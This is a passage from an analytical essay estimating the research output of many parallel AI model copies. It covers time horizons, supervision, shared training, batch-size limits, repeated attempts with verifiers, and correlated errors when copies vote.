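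One of his examples breaks the rule. He starts with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed and says the operator could instead run a fifth as many at 125 times human speed, which would do 360,000 years of work in three days. But this is a 25-fold increase in speed, so k is 5 and the number of copies has to fall by a factor of 125, to 14,400. Those copies would do about 14,400 years of work in three days and would need 2.4 months to do the full 360,000.

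Running fewer, faster copies makes sense when a result is urgent or when the work doesn't divide into enough separate tasks. With 800 fast copies, the laboratory would still do nearly nine times as much work as the human field, and it would finish a long chain of reasoning 25 times faster than with 100,000 slow ones. But a fast copy also loses more thinking time to delays. If it waits 16 hours overnight for a reviewer or an experiment, it loses the equivalent of 400 hours of human thinking, or ten working weeks.

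### How long a copy stays on track

Extra running time helps only if the copy is still doing useful work. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length by the geometric mean of their successful times, or by an estimate where it has no reliable time. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the agent's chance of success on this curve is 50% and 80%.

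A time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of a task, and METR stresses that it doesn't show how long an agent can run. An agent four times as fast as a person would spend three hours on a task that takes a person 12 hours. Solving a thousand one-hour problems also doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, since many people or copies could share the work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By May 2026, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had reached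 16 hours. METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable.

The 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon, and it is the better guide to unattended work because mistakes build up over a long project. A project of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only about 11% of the time if nobody catches the errors. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that even a rapidly growing 50% horizon doesn't show that a model is reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

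The latest values are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra, who also works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are often guesses. When METR (2026) expanded the test, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the test could hardly measure the upper limit of its ability.

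Choices in the analysis also affect the estimated horizons. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its model lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is easier to trust than any single horizon.

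Even the trend in AI time horizons is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

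Results from everyday research are less impressive than the test scores. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents in October 2026 completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October results imply that the agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person roughly two hours. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, a job that suits a worker who never sleeps, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

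Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tests greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal task horizon. Part of the gap is probably because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real research depends on earlier work and on colleagues' judgement.

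METR has since tried to test more of this judgement, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results as showing continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

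In another METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models worked separately on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best models improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Even the best model was better value than a human only up to a budget of about $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the contest was already highly optimised when the models began, but the result gives reason not to assume that doubling the running time doubles the progress.

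### How often somebody has to check

How long a copy can work unattended limits how much it gains from nights and weekends. Suppose a person checks a copy's work during an eight-hour day, 250 days a year, the checks take no time, and the copy works at human speed. After the last check of the day, the copy continues until it needs another, then waits for the person to return.

| Hours a copy can work between checks | Hours worked per year | Advantage over a human's 2,000 hours |
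|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 2 |
| 16, a whole night | 6,000 | 3 |
| 64, a whole weekend | 8,400 | 4.2 |

In the main example, each copy is as able as a human researcher, and human researchers can often work for days without supervision. An advantage close to 4.2 is therefore reasonable, before subtracting time for breakdowns. At that rate, the 100,000 copies would do about 420,000 work-years a year. If they needed a check after every two to eight hours, they would do only 125,000 to 200,000. The laboratory could recover some of the difference by keeping enough other tasks ready for the night, or by using automatic tests instead of human reviewers.

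## Training once, copying the result and learning in parallel

To grow from 10,000 human researchers to 20,000, a field has to educate 10,000 more people. Each needs more than twenty years of education, mostly to learn what their colleagues already know, for a total of over 200,000 years. A laboratory running 100,000 copies of a model can add another 100,000 without repeating the months of training, paying only to run them.

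Somebody still has to pay for the training, and the cost per copy depends on how many copies share it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has figures for both humans and models. It uses Ajeya Cotra's estimate that human learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations, and it supposes that a future model trained with 10²⁹ operations would be as capable as a human. (MacAskill and Moorhouse call this hypothetical model GPT-6, but they wrote before a model of that name existed.)

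The last column below compares training per work-year, assuming that a person works for 40 years after finishing their education and that a newer model replaces the copies after one year, by which time each copy has done 4.2 work-years.

| Copies | Training operations per copy | Compared with one human's learning | Per work-year, compared with a human career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10²⁶ | 100 times as much | About 1,000 times as much |
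| 100,000 | 10²⁴ | The same | About 10 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 10²³ | A tenth as much | About the same |

The cost of training is split among the copies in the same way. A $10 billion training run would cost $10 million per copy with 1,000 copies and $10,000 per copy with a million.

Even with 100,000 copies, training is a large part of the total cost. In Steinhardt's forecast for 2030, training takes as much computation as running all 100,000 for eighteen years. The training cost per copy is low only when it is spread over far more copies, for example because the developer also sells the model to millions of customers.

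### How inefficiently models learn

The table relies on MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, measured in computation. This is 10²⁹ operations for the model divided by 10²⁴ for the human, and both numbers are uncertain. The human figure corresponds to about 32 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same uncertain guess used for emulated brains. The model's figure extrapolates the growth of training runs and assumes that the result would match a human, so the ratio doesn't come from comparing an actual model with a person.

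Models also need far more data than humans do. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that they are a millionth as efficient as humans at using examples during training. It also gives the optimists' reply that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and that has been improving.

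This is a good reply about the cost of training. If a system learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person but is copied 100,000 times, it needs no more training per copy than the person does. But copying doesn't help when data are scarce. If only thirty records of a rare experiment exist, making a million copies of a slow learner doesn't give it any more records to learn from.

Some of the inefficiency may also come from how much experience each kind of mind can get. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, if the best balance of computation and data for AI models also applied to brains, a brain would learn best from about 10,000 times as much data as it gets in one lifetime. A person is limited to one lifetime of data, but copies of a model can pool their experience.

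### How copies pool what they learn

The best-known argument about this comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce the standard method for training neural networks and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with analog hardware that learns by exploiting its own physical quirks. Such hardware has the same problem as brains: what one machine knows is useless to any other and is lost when the hardware fails. A new machine can learn it only by imitating the old one's outputs, which is "a slow and painful process".

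Identical digital copies can share what they learn more directly:

1. Each copy uses the same weights but works on different material, such as different documents, problems or users.
2. Each copy computes a gradient from its own results. This is a list showing how a small change in each weight would have made those results better or worse.
3. A central computer averages the gradients.
4. The computer adjusts the weights slightly in the direction of the average, and every copy loads the new weights.

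Suppose training on one copy's experience would raise a certain weight by 0.004, and training on another's would lower it by 0.002. Averaging the two changes raises the shared weight by 0.001. Averaging over many copies keeps the lessons they have in common and mostly cancels out the oddities of single cases. This works because each weight does the same job in every copy, whereas the connections in two people's brains don't correspond.

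The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* summarises a 2025 talk in which Hinton said that this makes digital minds "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". That is plausible given the sizes involved. The large open-weight model in the earlier hardware example has about 500 gigabytes of weights, as much data as some 800,000 books. But Hinton is comparing how quickly knowledge spreads, not how quickly it is discovered. However large an update is, the copies can't learn more from it than they have experienced between them.

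Developers already train models this way. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment with an image-recognition model. Increasing the number of chips from 8 to 256, a factor of 32, cut training time from 29 hours to one, with the same accuracy.

Steinhardt applied the idea to models in use. If a million copies learn in parallel at human speed, they gather a million days of experience each day, or roughly 2,500 years. He thought a million copies was plausible because the hardware for training his 2030 model could run 1.5 million. He also guessed that ChatGPT was producing about 50,000 person-days of text a day in early 2023, and twentyfold growth would bring that to a million. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI imply 26 million copies.

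However, how much the copies would learn from 2,500 years of experience depends heavily on their learning efficiency, which Steinhardt doesn't adjust for. If models needed a million times as many examples as people, a million copies would together learn about as much in a day as one person does. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the ratio describes a model learning from scratch, and a trained model already has most of the concepts it needs.

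### When more parallel experience stops helping

The data used for one update is called a batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate average, but with diminishing returns, just as adding 10,000 replies to an opinion poll that already has 10,000 hardly changes the result. The critical batch size is roughly the point at which these diminishing returns begin to matter.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a simple formula for it. If B is the batch size and B_crit the critical size, the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance is

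K = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B),

where K_min is the number needed with an extremely large batch. Multiplying K by B gives the total amount of material.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to the minimum | Material, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

If a laboratory already at the critical size used 100 times as many copies, it would only cut the number of updates by about half. The critical size varies between tasks, and the 2018 experiments found values from 20 to over 10 million.

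Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size for two open language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They continued training from saved versions of each model for 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as smaller ones. This critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models, so the critical size doesn't seem to grow much with model size, at least over this range.

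*Power Lines* (2025) describes a similar limit for BERT, an older language model. Researchers had cut its training time from three days to 76 minutes by using larger batches, but doubling the batch size again, to 16.8 million tokens, gave no further speed-up. That was above the critical size, which *Power Lines* had put at 12 million tokens.

Steinhardt expected little loss from learning in parallel because batches "in the millions" were already routine. But for language models, those batches contain millions of tokens, not millions of copies. At human speed, 100,000 copies write 17 million tokens in about 20 seconds, so the laboratory would have to update every copy about three times a minute to use all their experience efficiently.

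That might be possible when a computer can score each attempt immediately. In research, finding out whether an approach worked may take a day or more. By then the copies have written 72 billion tokens, over 4,000 times the critical size. The laboratory could divide this material into smaller batches and train the model on them one after another, but all of it would come from copies using the old weights. Later batches would increasingly show mistakes the model no longer makes.

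Li and colleagues studied this limit in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and learns from scores. Their model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem. After they adjusted the size of each weight change to suit the batch (the attempts used for one update), the model learned about equally well from each attempt in batches of 512 to 8,192. This no longer held at 16,384 and above. If 100,000 copies each contributed one attempt, the batch would be about twelve times the largest size at which learning per attempt held steady.

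This limit may not apply to other tasks. Li and colleagues used only 4,853 problems, so their largest batches covered much of the set, and better tuning might have helped. But the general pattern still holds in newer work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the critical batch size as the point beyond which larger batches use tokens less efficiently.

Some skills are also hard to practise in parallel. According to the essay on Patel's website, a thousand agents can work on identical copies of a programming task, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build imitations of common websites and programs, but this takes a lot of work. The more a research skill depends on live systems or people, the less having many copies speeds up learning it.

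### What copies share after release

Most models stop changing once their developers release them. El Destape's *Exjefes de Google y Apple se unen para lanzar la IA definitiva* reports on Trajectory, a start-up that wants models to keep learning while people use them (continual learning). Each improvement now requires another round of training, testing and release, which can take weeks or months.

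Trajectory cites programming tools as an early example of learning from users. Some platforms record how people correct the model's code and use these records to release improved versions often. One user's correction can then improve the model for everyone, which is already a form of shared learning. But the copies do not learn as they work, and the developer still has to train and release each new version.

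For now, copies mostly share what they learn as text. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes systems that store notes in large collections of files and insert them into an agent's context when they seem relevant. These systems often pick irrelevant notes, so an answer about fruit flies might end with a remark about the user's job search. The essay presents nightly updates to a model's weights as a goal for the future.

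Even so, notes can help a great deal. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved lessons from its successes, failures and later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Other copies could use the same notes immediately.

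When copies share knowledge through written notes, every copy needs the notes in its context, and longer contexts reduce the number of copies that a machine can run efficiently. Weight updates avoid this problem. Copies can partly avoid it too if the machine processes the notes once and stores the result for all of them to use.

Larger context windows might make weight updates unnecessary for much of this learning. The essay on Patel's website mentions the common view that new employees need at least six months to become productive, and discusses whether a model could keep those six months in its context. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, which would produce 30 million tokens of thought at human speed. The model would therefore need a window far larger than one million tokens or very good summaries.

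### Why the weights stay fixed

One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) explains that training adjusts the weights to suit the current material. If old tasks are missing from that material, nothing protects the weights those tasks depend on. The network can lose an old skill even if it has room for both the old and the new.

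The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Erden considers this impractical for an agent that learns throughout its life, because the store of examples keeps growing. The objection is weaker for a laboratory with one central model, because the laboratory can keep the original training data, replay a selection and test the new weights before any copy uses them. Such tests matter more when all 100,000 copies receive the same update, since a bad one would damage them all at once.

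Forgetting was still an active research problem in 2026. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists several new methods for replay and for protecting old knowledge during training.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly after it received graded answers to practice problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, it submitted only three edits in eight sessions, and each session began from the original weights, so the experiment didn't show that improvements can accumulate, as continual learning requires. As of late November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication.

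According to the same article, an edit by a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had a larger effect in another test. The edit changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

### Learning from another agent's record

Copies can also learn from recordings of other agents' actions, but a recording may leave out something essential. Genewein and colleagues note this problem and cite a 2021 paper in which Ortega and others found that watching another agent is not always enough to learn how to act.

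Suppose an engineer's records show that every time she opened one of ten machines, it was the faulty one. She knew which to open because a colleague had phoned her, but the records don't include the calls. A model trained on these records may learn that whichever machine gets opened is faulty. When it has to choose, it picks a machine at random and then takes its own choice as evidence that the machine is faulty. More records of the same kind would only make it more confident.

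Identical copies that share gradients largely avoid this problem. Each gradient comes from a copy that used the same weights and acted on information it had, so learning from it is much like learning from the model's own experience. The problem is greater when a model learns from records of human experts, or of agents with access to different information. A copy then usually needs to try the task itself and observe the result.

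### How to count shared learning

In the main example, each copy is as able as a human researcher. That ability already includes everything the model gained from training, so multiplying the 420,000 work-years by another factor for shared training would count the same benefit twice.

Shared learning can still save time at the start of a project. If 100,000 copies each needed six months of work to learn how a field operates in practice, they would spend 50,000 work-years on it, or about 12% of their first year's output. If one copy can learn this and pass it on in notes, the laboratory saves nearly all of that time. If it can't be put into notes and the weights stay fixed, the copies may have to relearn much of it whenever their context fills up, and could lose more than 12% of that output.

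Any learning that changes the weights should count as an increase in each copy's ability. For a model with fixed weights, that increase comes only with the next version, so it makes sense to estimate output separately for each version.

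## When many attempts find better answers, and when they repeat mistakes

The laboratory's 420,000 work-years include time that several copies spend on the same problem. How much the extra attempts help depends mainly on whether the laboratory has a verifier, meaning a test, proof checker or experiment that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the verifier is reliable, the laboratory needs only one success among thousands of failures. Otherwise it has to choose among the copies' answers, usually by voting or averaging, and a mistake that most copies share will win the vote.

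### One success is enough if a verifier can find it

If one attempt has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and about 300 give 95%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 100,000 attempts |
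|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the main weakness of this approach. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. But if a solution needs an idea that the model would produce once in 10³⁰ attempts, no feasible number of copies is likely to find it.

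Running attempts at the same problem in parallel also wastes some work. If 100 copies each try a different problem with p at 1%, they solve one on average. If they all try the same problem, they solve 0.63 on average, because any success after the first adds nothing. The laboratory could avoid this by running the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success, but that takes longer.

### What repeated attempts have achieved

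Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source software, each with automatic tests for checking a fix. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt result from any system was 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt by either of two stronger models, for less than a third of the price.

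Each tenfold increase in attempts often raised the share of problems solved by a similar amount. If every problem were equally hard, the formula would predict much faster progress. With a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts should have solved about 99% of the problems. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems per attempt. If those problems were equally hard, it should have solved 86% of them after 10,000 attempts, but it solved only 7.1%. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition can help, because a few easier problems may account for most of it. The Pythia models solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because their training included less code.

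Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, all posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Five models made one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

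Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and the number of conjectures solved rose to five. The original run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

The chance of success per attempt, p, varied widely between conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved five: one in all six attempts, one in all four, one in two of four, and two in one of three. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. Its average chance per attempt on those 56 is therefore probably below 2%. These failures don't show which of the 56 are hopeless, because the model would still fail all three attempts 30% of the time at a conjecture it could solve one time in three. Using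 brute force to find out, with 100,000 attempts at $300 each, would cost $30 million for a single conjecture.

The test's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So AI may still be able to resolve a conjecture after several attempts by one model have failed. But as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, when developers announce successes, they often don't disclose how many attempts failed or what they cost. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the success is due to a better model and how much to more attempts.

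### When the verifier is wrong

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. They also checked 122 problems from the programming contest set and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected some supposedly correct solutions.

A test that rejects right answers wastes attempts, but one that accepts wrong answers is worse when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the test also passes 1% of wrong answers. About 99 of every 100 answers that pass will then be wrong, and making more attempts won't change that proportion. When right answers are rarer, the test therefore has to pass a smaller share of wrong ones to be equally reliable.

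Lean almost eliminates this problem for proofs, but writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. Epoch AI describes an AI-generated answer to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

Another option is to have one model check another's answers, but this works badly if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models to judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have chosen the same one. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when it would have chosen differently.

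### How much a vote adds

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If members are more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse. When each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

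Copies of one model don't meet the condition of independence, because they find the same questions hard. A standard formula from statistics estimates how many independent voters a group is worth. If N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would vary as much as the average of N correlated ones. It comes from averaging numerical estimates, where it is exact, and is only a rough guide for votes.

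| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 1,000 copies count as | 100,000 copies count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many copies vote, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Adding more copies of a model to a majority vote eventually stops helping. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 90% of the time on seven out of ten questions but only 10% of the time on the other three. One copy scores 66% on average. With many copies, the majority will almost always choose the model's more common answer, which is right for the seven easier questions and wrong for the three hard ones. The group then scores 70%, and adding more copies doesn't raise the score further.

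Brown and colleagues saw the same limit on a set of mathematics problems. As the number of attempts by a small Llama 3 model rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing the final answer by majority vote, by a second model's score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct, so these methods often failed to choose a right answer even when the model had produced one.

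### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from several developers may not solve the problem, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens, using existing results from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

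Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. These percentages also differ from the ρ in the formula above, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. It is more worrying that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and designs. Replacing old models with better ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that are shared.

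Models don't always choose the same wrong answer, even on the hardest questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. The share of models that picked the most popular wrong answer varied fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected from random guessing, up to 100%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair, because nobody knows which model will do best until they have the answers. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a vote could do little to correct them.

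### Good ideas that resemble one another

Research also needs new ideas, and because many different ideas can be good, it matters how much the answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They then scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

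Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this last comparison makes the similarity look more striking than it is. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, even if they express different ideas. For pairs of answers with different ideas, they found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some of the effect remains. Neither team measured how varied human answers to the same requests would be.

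In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. If research ideas followed the same pattern, about 80,000 of the laboratory's 100,000 copies would start with the same approach, and the other 20,000 would try something else. Those 20,000 might be enough to find a better answer if a verifier checked the results, but they would be outvoted if the copies chose the answer by vote.

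GPT-6 Astra's repeated solutions to Erdős problems also show some variety. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought its six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three. Its two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) studied how varied people's ideas are when they get them from a model. In one task, people used ChatGPT to invent a toy that included a brick and a fan, and only 6% of their ideas were unique. People who worked without ChatGPT produced more varied ideas.

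Ideas that resemble one another can still be good individually. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste and stopping employees from leaving. Five human raters scored each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and the two scores were multiplied to give a creativity score. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, since usefulness was about equal.

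This fits the evidence of sameness, because the raters scored each idea by itself. A thousand ideas could each beat a typical human idea and still be versions of one another. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider literature, reports that AI improves individual creative work across several fields but reduces the variety of the whole. At best, then, we should expect 100,000 copies to produce ideas of high average quality, with far fewer distinct directions than copies.

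### Whether a varied group beats the best individual

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that developers should build communities of different AI agents rather than one supremely capable model. A varied community searches more widely, is slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can include both cautious and speculative members. In the paper's example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for decades, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. The correct explanation, bacterial infection, survived because a few dissenters kept working on it.

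They also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In Hong and Page's model, each solver improves a solution until they get stuck, then another continues from there. The theorem assumes that every solver gets stuck somewhere, but that for any solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. It then compares two groups from a very large pool:

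1. The top performers all turn out to be copies of the single best solver, so the whole group gets stuck wherever she does.
2. A large enough random group includes every type of solver, so somebody can always make the next improvement, and the group reaches the best solution.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions practically contain its conclusion, so we can learn little about real teams from it. For instance, human experts are not clones. In later simulations by Grim, Singer and others (2019), the result depended on the type of problem. Random groups did well when the quality of one solution was a poor guide to the quality of similar ones, but experts did better when it was a better guide.

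Thompson's objection is weaker for AI models, because a laboratory that runs only its best model does have a team of clones. But two of the theorem's assumptions are still doubtful. The first is that at least one member of the pool can improve any given imperfect solution. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts suggest that a pool of current models may have no member that can. The second is that every member recognises an improvement, which amounts to assuming a perfect verifier.

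### Ways to make the copies differ

Mixing models is the most direct way to add variety. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, two models made the same mistake about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared a basic design. Choosing models that share neither reduces the overlap, but much of it remains. The Colombian test suggests that the gain from mixing depends on having a verifier. With a perfect verifier, the 15 models would have scored 98.4%, eight points more than the best model alone, while a vote among them scored six points less than that model.

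Changing the instructions is easier. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out the most common answer and avoid it. Under these instructions, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas only rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers couldn't be classified. Brown and colleagues suggest that copies might differ more if each could see what others had already tried, but they didn't test this because they kept every attempt separate.

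In Hu and colleagues' experiment, giving GPT-4.1 agents different personalities didn't improve their teams' creativity scores, which were 0.267 with personalities and 0.269 without. The teams with personalities had more useful but less novel ideas. Increasing the team from three agents to six didn't help either.

The way agents worked together mattered more, at least for a weaker model. A single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253. GPT-4.1 teams that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, while teams that kept proposing new ideas and comparing them with old ones scored 0.308. The method made little difference for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, when it was set to its highest level of reasoning.

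Developers could also train models to be more varied. Jiang and colleagues favour this because users wouldn't have to do anything, but Schaeffer and colleagues reply that Jiang's team didn't test whether it works. Training several models from scratch would lose part of the advantage of copying, since each would need its own expensive training run. Giving copies of one model further training on different material would cost less, but the copies would probably keep many of their shared mistakes.

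### What to subtract from the laboratory's work

The voting formula applies when all the copies answer the same question. If they work on separate tasks, such as writing different programs, each finished task still counts, so the formula doesn't show that 100,000 copies are worth only 3.3 researchers.

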